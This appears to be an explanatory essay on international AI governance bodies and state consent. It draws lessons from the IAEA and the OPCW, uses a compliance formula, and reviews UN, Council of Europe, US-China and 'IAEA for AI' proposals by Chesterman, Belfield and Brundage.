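# International AI institutions and the limits of state consent: lessons from the IAEA and other treaty bodies

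## How treaty bodies get their powers and how states withhold consent

International AI institutions are organisations through which states would agree on rules for artificial intelligence and check compliance with them. A few exist, and many more have only been proposed. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews forty-nine proposals for new ones. Many are modelled on older treaty bodies, which are organisations that administer a treaty or check compliance with it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes peaceful nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verifies compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1997 treaty in which 193 states have renounced such weapons.

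Neither body has police or an army. Each has roughly the powers over a state that the state has agreed to give it, and an AI institution would start from the same position. A state can often block enforcement of a rule by refusing inspection, blocking a vote or leaving, so the value of any such institution depends heavily on what happens after a refusal.

### Consent and the main exception to it

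International law generally binds states only if they consent, unlike domestic law, which binds people who never agreed to it. The classic statement of this principle is the 1927 Lotus judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice. In August 1926 the French steamer Lotus collided with the Turkish Boz-Kourt on the high seas, and eight Turkish sailors and passengers died. Turkey prosecuted a French officer, Lieutenant Demons, and France objected that Turkey had to identify a rule of international law permitting the prosecution. The two governments took the dispute to the court, which sided with Turkey. The judges reasoned that legal rules for states come from the states' own will, expressed in treaties or in customs they generally accept, so no one may presume a restriction on a state's independence. France therefore had to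 identify a rule against the prosecution, and the court found none.

Under the principle of state consent, an international rule binds a state, and international inspectors may inspect it, only if the state has agreed, with few exceptions. The judges also held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless a rule permits it. Inspectors from an international body need permission for much the same reason. Under its Statute, the IAEA applies safeguards to a state's own nuclear activities at that state's request.

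The IAEA's origins show how much the need for state consent can limit an institution's powers. In 1946 the United States, Britain and Canada proposed an international organisation with exclusive control of atomic power, from owning raw materials to running power plants. The Soviet Union distrusted Western motives and rejected the plan (Chesterman 2021, *Weapons of Mass Disruption*). The IAEA, founded in 1957, rests on a more modest exchange in which states receive help with peaceful nuclear technology and promise not to use it for bombs.

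Customary international law slightly loosens the principle of state consent. Trapp and Tang (2021), in *Enhancing the Management and Enforcement of Compliance*, treat the ban on using chemical weapons as a customary rule that applies to every state, including those outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. But the customary rule only prohibits use and does not give inspectors a right to enter factories.

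The Security Council is the main exception. The United Nations Charter bars the organisation from intervening in essentially domestic matters, but exempts enforcement measures under Chapter VII. To use these measures, the Council must first determine that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. It may then order economic sanctions and the cutting of transport and communications, or, if it considers these inadequate, military action. Under Article 25 all members agree to carry out the Council's decisions, so a decision can bind a state that argued against it. Even this power rests on a kind of consent, since states accepted Article 25 when they joined the United Nations, but that consent is general and they cannot withdraw it case by case.

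Any of the UN Security Council's five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto a substantive decision by voting against it. Such a decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, including the concurring votes of the permanent members, though by long practice an abstention does not count as a veto. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only from voting on certain decisions about peaceful settlement. This duty does not extend to Chapter VII, so a permanent member may lawfully veto sanctions against itself.

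### What a treaty body may do

A treaty body may have up to four powers. It may set rules, gather and judge evidence on whether states keep their commitments (verification), formally find that a state has broken a rule, and enforce the rules by penalizing the violator or forcing it to comply. These powers overlap in practice. Dunworth (2019), in *Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-Related Treaties*, places compliance and enforcement on a continuum and gives the example of a state admitting foreign prison inspectors, which can be described as either compliance or enforcement. The distinction is still useful because states have delegated some of these powers far more than others.

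The IAEA writes safety standards, but the central promise not to acquire nuclear weapons comes from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. The agency checks compliance through safeguards, which are accounting, monitoring and inspection of nuclear material under an agreement with each state. Its 35-member Board of Governors decides whether a state has complied. The agency itself can only cut off assistance, recall materials and suspend membership rights, so heavier enforcement depends on referring the violation to the Security Council.

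The Chemical Weapons Convention itself contains the basic ban, but OPCW member states can extend the lists of controlled chemicals, as they did in 2019 after attacks with Novichok nerve agents. Inspectors verify compliance, and the Executive Council, a committee of member states, decides whether a state has violated the Convention. The Convention's article *Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance, Including Sanctions* allows the conference of all members to suspend a violator's rights or recommend collective measures, and requires it to bring especially grave cases to the UN Security Council and General Assembly.

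Both bodies have real power to verify compliance and find violations, but little power to enforce. Dunworth attributes this to the international system as a whole, which has no supreme body with authority to punish violations. Moving from a finding to enforcement can also be slow. The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, over uranium traces at undeclared sites that Iran had not explained. Referring Iran to the UN Security Council took a separate resolution, and that vote came fifteen months later, in September 2026, according to Reuters' *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Russia and China voted against the resolution, and both can veto enforcement action in the Security Council.

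### Five ways to withhold consent

A state can withhold consent at any stage in the life of an agreement.

- It can decline to join. Syria was outside the Chemical Weapons Convention when the use of chemical weapons in its civil war first drew an international response.
- It can join without accepting the stronger powers. The United States is a party to the Biological Weapons Convention but rejected a proposed method of verifying it, out of concern for proprietary information, as Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, note.
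- It can deny access. Iran has kept IAEA inspectors out of the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, and had still not readmitted them when Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reported on the Board's meeting that November.
- It can block a collective decision. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls, decides by consensus, and Russia has faced accusations of using that rule to stop updates to the control lists.
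- It can withdraw. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018.

Most ways of withholding consent are lawful. A state may decline to join a treaty, and a member may block a consensus if the rules require one. Many treaties also let members withdraw, and a state can leave the IAEA by written notice. But a state that has signed an inspection agreement usually breaches it by denying inspectors access, and the treaty body can then find the state in breach.

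Governments rarely state such a refusal outright. Iran told the agency in November 2026 that talks on monitoring could not go ahead under military threat, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). Two months earlier, its ambassador had called safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible", while its president offered verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The military danger may be real, but offering verification as part of a deal also makes an existing duty something to negotiate over.

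Treaty drafters have tried to deal with the problem by collecting consent in advance. States that join the Chemical Weapons Convention agree to challenge inspections, the most intrusive power in the chemical regime. Any member may demand one at any site in another member state, and the host has no right to refuse. By 2021, when Trapp and Tang wrote, no member had demanded one. They suggest that the political threshold was too high, since a request amounts to an open accusation.

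### When cheating pays

Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the OPCW, sets out the logic of deterrence in a foreword to Trapp and Tang: those who intend to use chemical weapons would hold back if they were certain of identification, prosecution and punishment. A short formula makes that reasoning more exact. Let G be what a state gains from cheating, d the chance that others detect it, f the chance that they act once they have detected it, and L what the state loses if they do. A state that complies gets nothing extra. A state that cheats can expect G minus d × f × L. Cheating therefore gains it nothing if

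G < d × f × L

This is the compliance condition. Some invented numbers, all with G at 100, show how it behaves.

| d (detection) | f (others act) | L (loss) | Expected loss | Does cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 200 | 108 | No |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 200 | 60 | Yes |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 200 | 100 | It breaks even |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 400 | 120 | No |

In the top row, the expected loss of 108 exceeds the gain of 100. If the chance that others act drops from 0.9 to 0.5, the expected loss falls to 60 and cheating becomes worthwhile, even though the inspectors are as good as before. Certain detection would then raise the expected loss only to 100, the break-even point, while doubling the penalty would raise it to 120. Because the terms are multiplied, the expected loss is zero if any one of them is zero. If a state is sure that nobody will act, neither the inspectors' skill nor the size of the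 threatened penalty matters.

How quickly others respond also matters. The condition assumes that the cheater keeps G even when others catch and punish it. If they act early enough to take the gain away, the state collects G only when it escapes punishment, which happens with probability 1 − d × f. In the case with an expected loss of 60, the expected gain then falls from 100 to 70, so the state still does slightly better by cheating.

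Withholding consent lowers one or more of these terms. A state lowers d when it stays outside a treaty, refuses the stronger inspection powers or shuts out inspectors, although other states can see that inspectors were shut out and may draw their own conclusions. Blocking a vote lowers f. Withdrawing from a treaty lowers d, and it also lowers L if the main penalty was the loss of membership benefits, which the state has already given up by leaving.

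The formula treats a state as a single calculating actor, which Dunworth calls the rational actor model. A rival school puts more weight on reputation, concern for the international system and officials' own commitment to the rules, and some of these motives are closer to habit than to calculation. Reputation could be counted as part of L, but a state may lose standing from a finding alone, whether or not anyone acts on it. The formula also leaves out domestic law. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention must make its prohibitions part of their criminal law, so a chemist who helps a violator risks prosecution at home. That protection is presumably weakest where the government itself orders the violation.

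Dunworth also notes that the vast majority of states pose no security risk to these treaties. Many joined the NPT for trade, for technical help or to look responsible. Their gain from cheating, G, is close to zero, so they would meet the condition for compliance under almost any inspectorate. A high compliance rate across all members is therefore poor evidence that enforcement works on the few states with something to gain.

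Inspection can itself harm a state, for example by exposing trade or military secrets. Members suffer this harm whether or not they cheat, so it mainly affects the decision to join. Suppose a state puts the harm at 10. It would then gain 110 instead of 100 by staying outside the treaty. An expected loss of 108 would still deter a member from cheating, but it would no longer be enough to make the state join.

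For AI, d depends on what international bodies may demand to see, whether inspectors can track AI development as they track uranium, and what happens when a state turns inspectors away. The veto and the violator's powerful friends affect f. Trade restrictions, control over the supply of advanced chips, sanctions and military force can raise L if someone is willing to use them. Cooperation against criminals and terrorists may be easier to obtain because G is smaller, since a government has less to gain from their attacks than from its own advantage over rivals. How much treaties change behaviour at all depends partly on motives that the formula omits.

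### Four answers to the problem

Writers on AI governance disagree about what to do when states can refuse consent. Some think an agency that depends on consent is still worth building, and Chesterman proposes an International Artificial Intelligence Agency modelled on the IAEA. Others reply that the nuclear model does not fit AI, and Maas and Villalobos caution that people who draw analogies with organisations founded decades ago may underestimate how much global governance has changed. A third group would enforce the rules through trade and access to chips, and reserve the benefits for states that accept the rules. A fourth group goes furthest, arguing that states must be ready to coerce those that refuse, by force if necessary, because a single outsider could endanger everyone else.

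## What international AI bodies can require of states

As of December 2026, international AI bodies have much less power than the IAEA or the OPCW. Some gather evidence or host discussions. A few agreements set rules, most of them voluntary. None of the bodies can send inspectors into a state that refuses them.

### The United Nations panel and dialogue

The UN General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty experts, serving in a personal capacity, who summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits each year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting open to all member states. According to *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026), a report by an advisory body to UN Secretary-General António Guterres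 helped bring about both.

Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue can bind a state. The founding resolution asks the Panel for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and the Dialogue's chairs produce a summary of it. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI.

The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the Panel released a preliminary report there. According to Hickok and colleagues, the report presents evidence of human rights violations, increased harm to women and children, and the erosion of democratic institutions. But the Panel has no mandate to rule that a particular government has broken its commitments. For many governments, the Dialogue's main value was being included in the discussion. Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a discussion on AI before, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai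 Safety Framework* (2026).

The Panel has an advantage over bodies that work by consensus, because a single powerful opponent could not stop it. The United States voted against the appointment of the Panel's members in February 2026 and lost by 117 votes to 2, joined only by Paraguay. The Panel's experts also need no government's permission to write about that government's AI industry. But the majority could overrule the United States so easily partly because the Panel demands nothing from anyone. It works from existing research and cannot compel a state or company to hand over unpublished test results.

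### Safety institutes and China's proposed organisation

Several governments have set up institutes that test AI models for dangerous abilities. Ten members founded an international network of these institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not among them. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety".

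The network comes closest to verification, because its members examine models. They develop common testing methods and have run joint tests. But the network has no treaty behind it, and its members have relied largely on voluntary agreements with developers for access to models before release. The tests measure models' capabilities, but without an agreed limit on what models may do, a bad result is not a violation.

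Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters, and President Xi Jinping promoted it at a summit of Pacific economies that November. China presented it as a way to coordinate rules and standards and to help developing countries share in AI. The 2025 proposal did not include a right to inspect or penalise members.

### Agreements that set rules

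The only treaty devoted to AI in general comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature in September 2024. The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. China and Russia have not signed.

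The convention binds only parties that have ratified it, and it enters into force only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. By September 2025, a year after it opened for signature, no signatory had ratified it.

Even a state that ratifies the convention keeps a great deal of freedom. It need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law. The convention also excludes national defence and most research on systems that are not yet in use. A government could therefore train a powerful model for its intelligence services with almost no obligations under the convention. Each party creates its own domestic oversight and reports to a conference of all the parties, which can make recommendations but cannot impose penalties.

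The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, launched on 9 November 2026, is voluntary. Its first signers were six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta were not among them. The signers promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents. The text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, so a signer could delay indefinitely without clearly breaking it.

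Two weeks later, according to allAfrica, French President Emmanuel Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders supported the Call. He argued that access to markets should depend on accepting its principles, which would put economic pressure on anyone who refused this voluntary text.

Voluntary declarations do not reliably attract the leading powers. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in November 2023. China also signed the declaration from the Paris summit in February 2025, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined.

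### The Bridgetown summit and the call for oversight

At the UN General Assembly's main week in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). On 23 November, the UN and Barbados hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown.

Guterres called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he urged member states to develop it within a year. In the formal appeal, as quoted by allAfrica, he asked states only to "begin discussions".

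The next day Guterres took the idea to the Security Council, asking for common baselines for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and common methods to "evaluate and verify risks" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). "Independent oversight" could mean anything from a published expert review to compulsory inspection, and states would have to agree on which. A Secretary-General can propose a framework but cannot impose one, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so a successor will inherit the one-year target.

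The summit's text, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips, so that poorer countries would have a basic level of computing power. These are offers of help more than demands on states, and the help could later give states a reason to join a stricter agreement.

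Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, was asked whether her country should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to an AI laboratory's models in an emergency. She agreed and called it a necessary "condition of the sale". A small state could in principle write that into a contract without waiting for a treaty. The switch would protect Barbados from a service it buys, but would give it no control over models that others build and use elsewhere.

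### Autonomous weapons

Talks on autonomous weapons show how slowly rules can develop when every state must agree. Once activated, these weapons can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. Governments have discussed them for more than a decade under the 1981 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts had a mandate to formulate elements of an agreement "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the agreement would be legally binding.

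*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes growing support in the group by 2025 for a two-part scheme that would ban weapons incapable of complying with the laws of war and restrict all others. Most states also endorsed the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". States still disagreed about whether existing law already requires such control. Austria and Pakistan argued that it does, while the United States considered such control useful guidance but not a legal duty.

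States disagreed even about the definition. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal", while most other states wanted to delete it, partly because it might exempt weapons that only injure people or damage property. Bruun and colleagues attribute these seemingly technical disputes to the states' interests in how many of their weapons a future agreement would cover. In September 2025, a group of 42 states said they were ready to negotiate, without specifying whether the result should be binding. Others replied that existing law was enough.

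On 21 November 2026 governments agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons and gave experts two years to draft a text. The governments again left the text's legal status undecided, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Decisions require consensus, so either country could block a treaty at the end of the two years.

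Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could move the talks to the General Assembly, which does not need consensus, or leave the United Nations. States took the second route for the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines, but China, Russia and the United States never joined it. An autonomous weapons treaty without those three would leave out much of the technology it was meant to control.

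### The positions of the United States and China

*Global Guardrails for Agentic AI* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2026) identifies two obstacles to the UN's ambitions: the United States and China are competing to dominate AI, and private companies hold most of the capability. Both governments now accept that they should talk about the dangers, but neither has offered to let an international body inspect its most advanced AI.

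Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. The vote against the UN Panel in February 2026 and the nonbinding proposal on autonomous weapons that November are consistent with this position. In May 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explained talks with China in terms of competition. He doubted that there would be discussions if China were ahead, and wanted to build American practices and values into the rules and then "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

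China has been friendlier to international institutions, at least in principle. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supported discussions within the UN on a new institution to govern AI, but also stressed respect for national sovereignty. China voted for the UN Panel's members in February 2026. In September, according to a Chinese account reported in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi told President Donald Trump that the two sides could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI. None of these statements offers foreign inspectors access to Chinese laboratories. Supporting a UN institution also commits a state to little while the institution's powers are undecided.

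The United States and China moved closer in 2026. During Trump's visit to China in May, they agreed to hold an official AI dialogue (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). On 20 September, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. American negotiators kept export controls on advanced chips out of these talks, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). The United States therefore kept one of its strongest sources of pressure on China but did not use it to obtain a commitment on safety.

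At a summit in Washington later that week, the two governments agreed on both the dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Their announcements match closely. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the American one refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and promises the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese one keeps the ordinary term and says "in November 2026". Neither passage mentions limits on AI development or outside checks. Both leaders had rebuffed calls from the American technology industry to slow down, according to *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026).

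In a speech in New York in November, Bessent said the two sides would exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and warn each other promptly about serious incidents, but they made no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). Exchanging test methods does not give either government access to the other's models.

The warning channel was also unfinished. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted in September that nobody had made clear which incidents would count. On 17 November the next talks were still due, and neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). It would therefore be hard to accuse a state of breaking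 the agreement if it stayed silent about an accident.

### What these bodies can do without a state's consent

The table compares the main bodies and agreements on the four tasks of a treaty body.

| Body or agreement | Sets rules | Verifies | Finds violations | Enforces | Major states outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Scientific Panel | No | No; reviews existing research | No | No | None formally; the US opposed it |
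| UN Global Dialogue | No | No | No | No | Open to all UN members |
| Council of Europe convention | Binding after ratification and entry into force | Parties report on themselves | No formal power | No | China, Russia |
| Network of AI institutes | Voluntary testing methods | Tests models, mostly with developers' help | No | No | China, Russia |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (2025 proposal) | Would coordinate standards | Not proposed | Not proposed | Not proposed | No member list in the proposal |
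| Paris Call | Voluntary | Outside testing "where appropriate" | No | No | US, China |
| Autonomous weapons talks | Text due in two years; legal status open | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | US, China and Russia take part |
| US–China dialogue | No | Exchange of testing practices | No | No | All other states |

None of these bodies can set a binding rule for an unwilling state, formally find it in violation or enforce anything against it. They can still do a small part of verification, because some evidence is available without the state's consent. The UN Panel can use published research. Testers can also examine any model whose developer releases its weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The US government's institute evaluated downloaded models from the Chinese company DeepSeek this way in September 2025. But these tests cannot reveal what a state is training in secret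 or how it uses a model it never releases.

In the compliance condition, outside testing can slightly raise d, the chance of detection. It does not affect f or L, because no international AI body can impose a penalty. The Security Council could in theory order sanctions over AI, but the United States and China can both veto them.

The European Union is a partial exception, because its institutions can bind member states that opposed a law. Its AI Act also lets the European Commission fine developers of general-purpose models, including foreign companies that sell in Europe but whose home governments never agreed to the law. The Commission has no such power over those governments, however, and the Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

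## The case for an AI agency that depends on consent

Supporters of an "IAEA for AI" want an agency with its own inspectors, which no existing AI body has. They accept that it could not inspect a country that refused, but argue that it would still be worth creating. They start with the deal that persuaded most countries to admit nuclear inspectors.

### The nuclear bargain

In December 1953 US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that countries with nuclear technology share it for peaceful purposes with countries that renounced the bomb. His speech, "Atoms for Peace", led to the creation of the IAEA four years later, and the NPT later formalised this exchange. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, which also hold vetoes in the Security Council. Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA safeguards to verify this. In return,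 these states keep a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers undertake to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament.

The bargain worked because the two groups wanted different things. Chesterman writes that states without nuclear weapons got access to technology, while the nuclear powers got an assurance that they would keep their military advantage, at least until an unspecified date. Refusing the bargain also limited a state's access to nuclear imports, because parties to the NPT may not export nuclear material or processing equipment to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material is under safeguards.

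Neither benefit arrived in full. Electricity "too cheap to meter" never came, and technology sharing achieved more in medicine and agriculture than in power generation. The disarmament promise had no deadline, and according to the IAEA's own history, the agency was "essentially irrelevant" to the Cold War arms race. Still, only nine states have nuclear weapons today, though the treaty may not be the only reason.

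### Chesterman's agency and its red lines

Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, wanted to repeat this bargain when he proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Agency in 2021. He thought that comprehensive global regulation of AI was unrealistic and probably undesirable, so he limited his agency to a few red lines. States would give up lethal autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control and agree not to develop AI systems that pose a real risk of escaping control. They would also periodically review whether progress called for limits on research.

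A further red line, on responsibility, would require states to prevent anyone from deploying an AI system that nobody can trace to an owner, operator or manufacturer. Chesterman compares this to the transponders that identify aircraft. He considers a public register of AI systems unworkable because it might need an entry for every computer program. He suggests that systems could instead carry a digital signature in their code.

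The agency would also set safety standards, share information about "rogue" systems and receive warnings of emergencies. For the warnings, Chesterman draws on the response to the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, which the Soviet government was slow to disclose. Within months, states adopted a treaty that obliges them to report nuclear accidents likely to affect their neighbours. But he doubts that a government would readily admit to losing control of an AI, especially if the AI might never be traced back to it.

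The AI agency would be structured like the IAEA. In most international organisations, the member states hold the power and a secretariat handles administration. The IAEA is unusual because its Board meets five times a year and appoints the organisation's head, while the full membership meets only annually. Chesterman would add ways for industry, academics and activists to take part, but he thinks only states can give the AI agency any enforcement power. The new agency would not need to be large. In 2021 the IAEA had about 2,500 staff, less than a quarter as many as Tokyo's fire department.

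Chesterman calls the weakness of international law "a feature, not a bug", arguing that "stricter laws would have fewer adherents; more robust institutions fewer members." A state may reject an agency that can punish but accept one that can only inspect and report.

There is a trade-off between an agency's powers and the size of its membership, but for frontier AI it matters more which states join than how many. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites 2025 estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15 percent. An agency with every state except those two would therefore oversee only about a tenth of it. Chesterman's argument works for frontier AI only if limiting the agency's powers would persuade the United States and China to join, and he describes both as "especially wary of constraint by external bodies".

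It is also less clear what the leading states would gain. In an excerpt from Chesterman's book published in Cosmos, countries such as the United States and China share AI technology around the world in exchange for promises not to weaponise it. But his red lines would also bind the states sharing the technology, whereas the nuclear powers kept their bombs. He answers that a lead in autonomous weapons cannot last, and that the leading states may come to fear a world in which everyone has them.

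Poorer countries have a clearer reason to join. Many cannot train advanced models and depend on foreign services or on models they can download. Gomes wants chips with built-in checks on their use, overseen by a body "functionally analogous" to the IAEA. Regional organisations such as the African Union would do some of the checking, so poorer countries would help carry out inspections as well as undergo them. Development banks could pay for pilot projects in health, farming and education.

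Chesterman was not confident that states would agree in time. Governments negotiated the nuclear regime with Hiroshima and Nagasaki in recent memory, but in 2021 he saw no comparable evidence of AI's destructive power. He warned that states might build the necessary institutions only after the first true AI emergency, while hurrying to prevent another.

### How the idea spread

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) dates the original proposal for an "IAEA for AI" to mid-2023, when academics, companies and leaders including the Pope and UN Secretary-General António Guterres took it up. Chesterman had proposed a version two years earlier. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, also pointed to the IAEA as a model. Belfield concedes that the early calls were open to criticism because they lacked a substantive plan.

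Senior politicians were discussing the idea by 2026. That September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The same month, a candidate to succeed Guterres as UN secretary-general called for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). Support from the IAEA was less certain, since its director general, Rafael Grossi, had spoken against global control of AI in a July interview, according to RIA Novosti's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026).

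### An agency that starts small

Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes the kind of plan he found missing in 2023. He describes four institutions: national rules for the largest AI training runs, an international agency to harmonise and monitor those rules, an agreement restricting chip exports to states that do not comply, and a joint project by the United States and its allies to train frontier models. The agency would have the same dual mandate as the IAEA. It would promote AI's benefits and share access to them, while setting safety standards and checking that states and companies follow them.

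The agency would grow in steps. National institutes would first test models, then share their methods and results, and governments would turn the shared practice into common standards at summits. Compliance checks would begin with published documents, looking at whether a company had released the safety policy it promised and whether that policy matched what independent testers found.

Remote monitoring would come later. In one method, an auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not respond in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, but the auditor learns nothing about what it is computing. Visits to data centres would come last. To help protect trade secrets, inspectors might examine only a random sample of chips for signs of tampering.

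Belfield takes this gradual approach from the IAEA. The agency's first safeguards, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, covered only research reactors and small power reactors. The model agreement for wider inspections came in the early 1970s, about thirteen years after the agency was founded. A government might therefore accept a modest AI agency now and stronger inspections later, once it trusts the inspectors.

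The precedent gives more reason for optimism about consent than about speed. Belfield expects a new generation of frontier models every one or two years, so a thirteen-year wait would span at least six generations. Governments have started on his first two steps but still have no common limits for an agency to check.

Belfield also answers three common objections to the nuclear analogy. One is that states agreed about the nuclear danger in 1957 but do not agree about AI. He replies that the leading states already accept that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that testing will provide evidence of how serious the threat is. His reply is most convincing for dangers that tests can measure, such as how much a model helps someone build a biological weapon. He admits that the risks from future generations of AI are less clear.

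Another objection is that AI is intangible software. Belfield accepts this for a finished model but not for the process of training it. If the trends he relies on continue, the largest training run in 2030 will use tens of millions of chips, five gigawatts of electricity, and 10,000 times as much computing as the training run for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Inspectors could then monitor training much as they monitor uranium enrichment. He acknowledges that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would weaken the case considerably.

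Belfield disputes some critics' claim that the IAEA has failed, replying that most assessments find it remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards and monitoring compliance. Belfield also notes that the agency's membership equals 92 percent of the UN's, but this is weak evidence of success because most members never wanted nuclear weapons.

A larger gap in Belfield's plan is that the agency may not include China. He thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely than one that includes it, given the general hostility between China and the United States, China's objections to chip controls and Western fears of espionage. Such an agency could reassure allies about one another, but it could do almost nothing to reassure the United States and China about each other.

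### Access and credibility

In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, reduces the idea to two requirements. The first is access. The agency would need to see enough of the chip supply chain to know where the biggest data centres are. It would inspect them to make sure nobody was removing chips or smuggling out model weights on a thumb drive, and it would audit the AI systems there against safety and security standards.

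The other requirement is credibility. Almost every government would have to trust the agency's expertise and impartiality. Brundage thinks rigorous procedures and a highly international staff could earn this trust. Credibility matters more when an agency cannot punish anyone, because its findings have an effect only if other governments believe them.

Brundage wrote while bombs were falling on Iran, which led him to concede that the IAEA's work there had not prevented a war. The agency arguably had both access and credibility, and by his account nobody really doubted its main conclusions about Iran. He concludes that an equivalent agency for AI may be necessary for some purposes but would not be sufficient. It could not tell governments what to do about a state that refused to follow the rules or a danger that the rules did not cover.

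He still sees value in what he calls "breathing room". Almost nobody wants AI to escape human control or to make biological weapons easy to build. Governments might therefore agree on minimum standards and let an agency audit everyone with very large amounts of computing power. Each competitor would then know that the others were meeting the standards, and would be under less pressure to abandon its own precautions.

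Even good inspectors may miss the detail that matters most. Brundage notes that the United States and Israel disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, a decision that is harder to verify than large-scale enrichment. An AI agency might track the ten largest data centres but struggle with the hundred largest. It might also miss that a company had switched off a safety feature that was slowing its research.

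### Lessons from five security agreements

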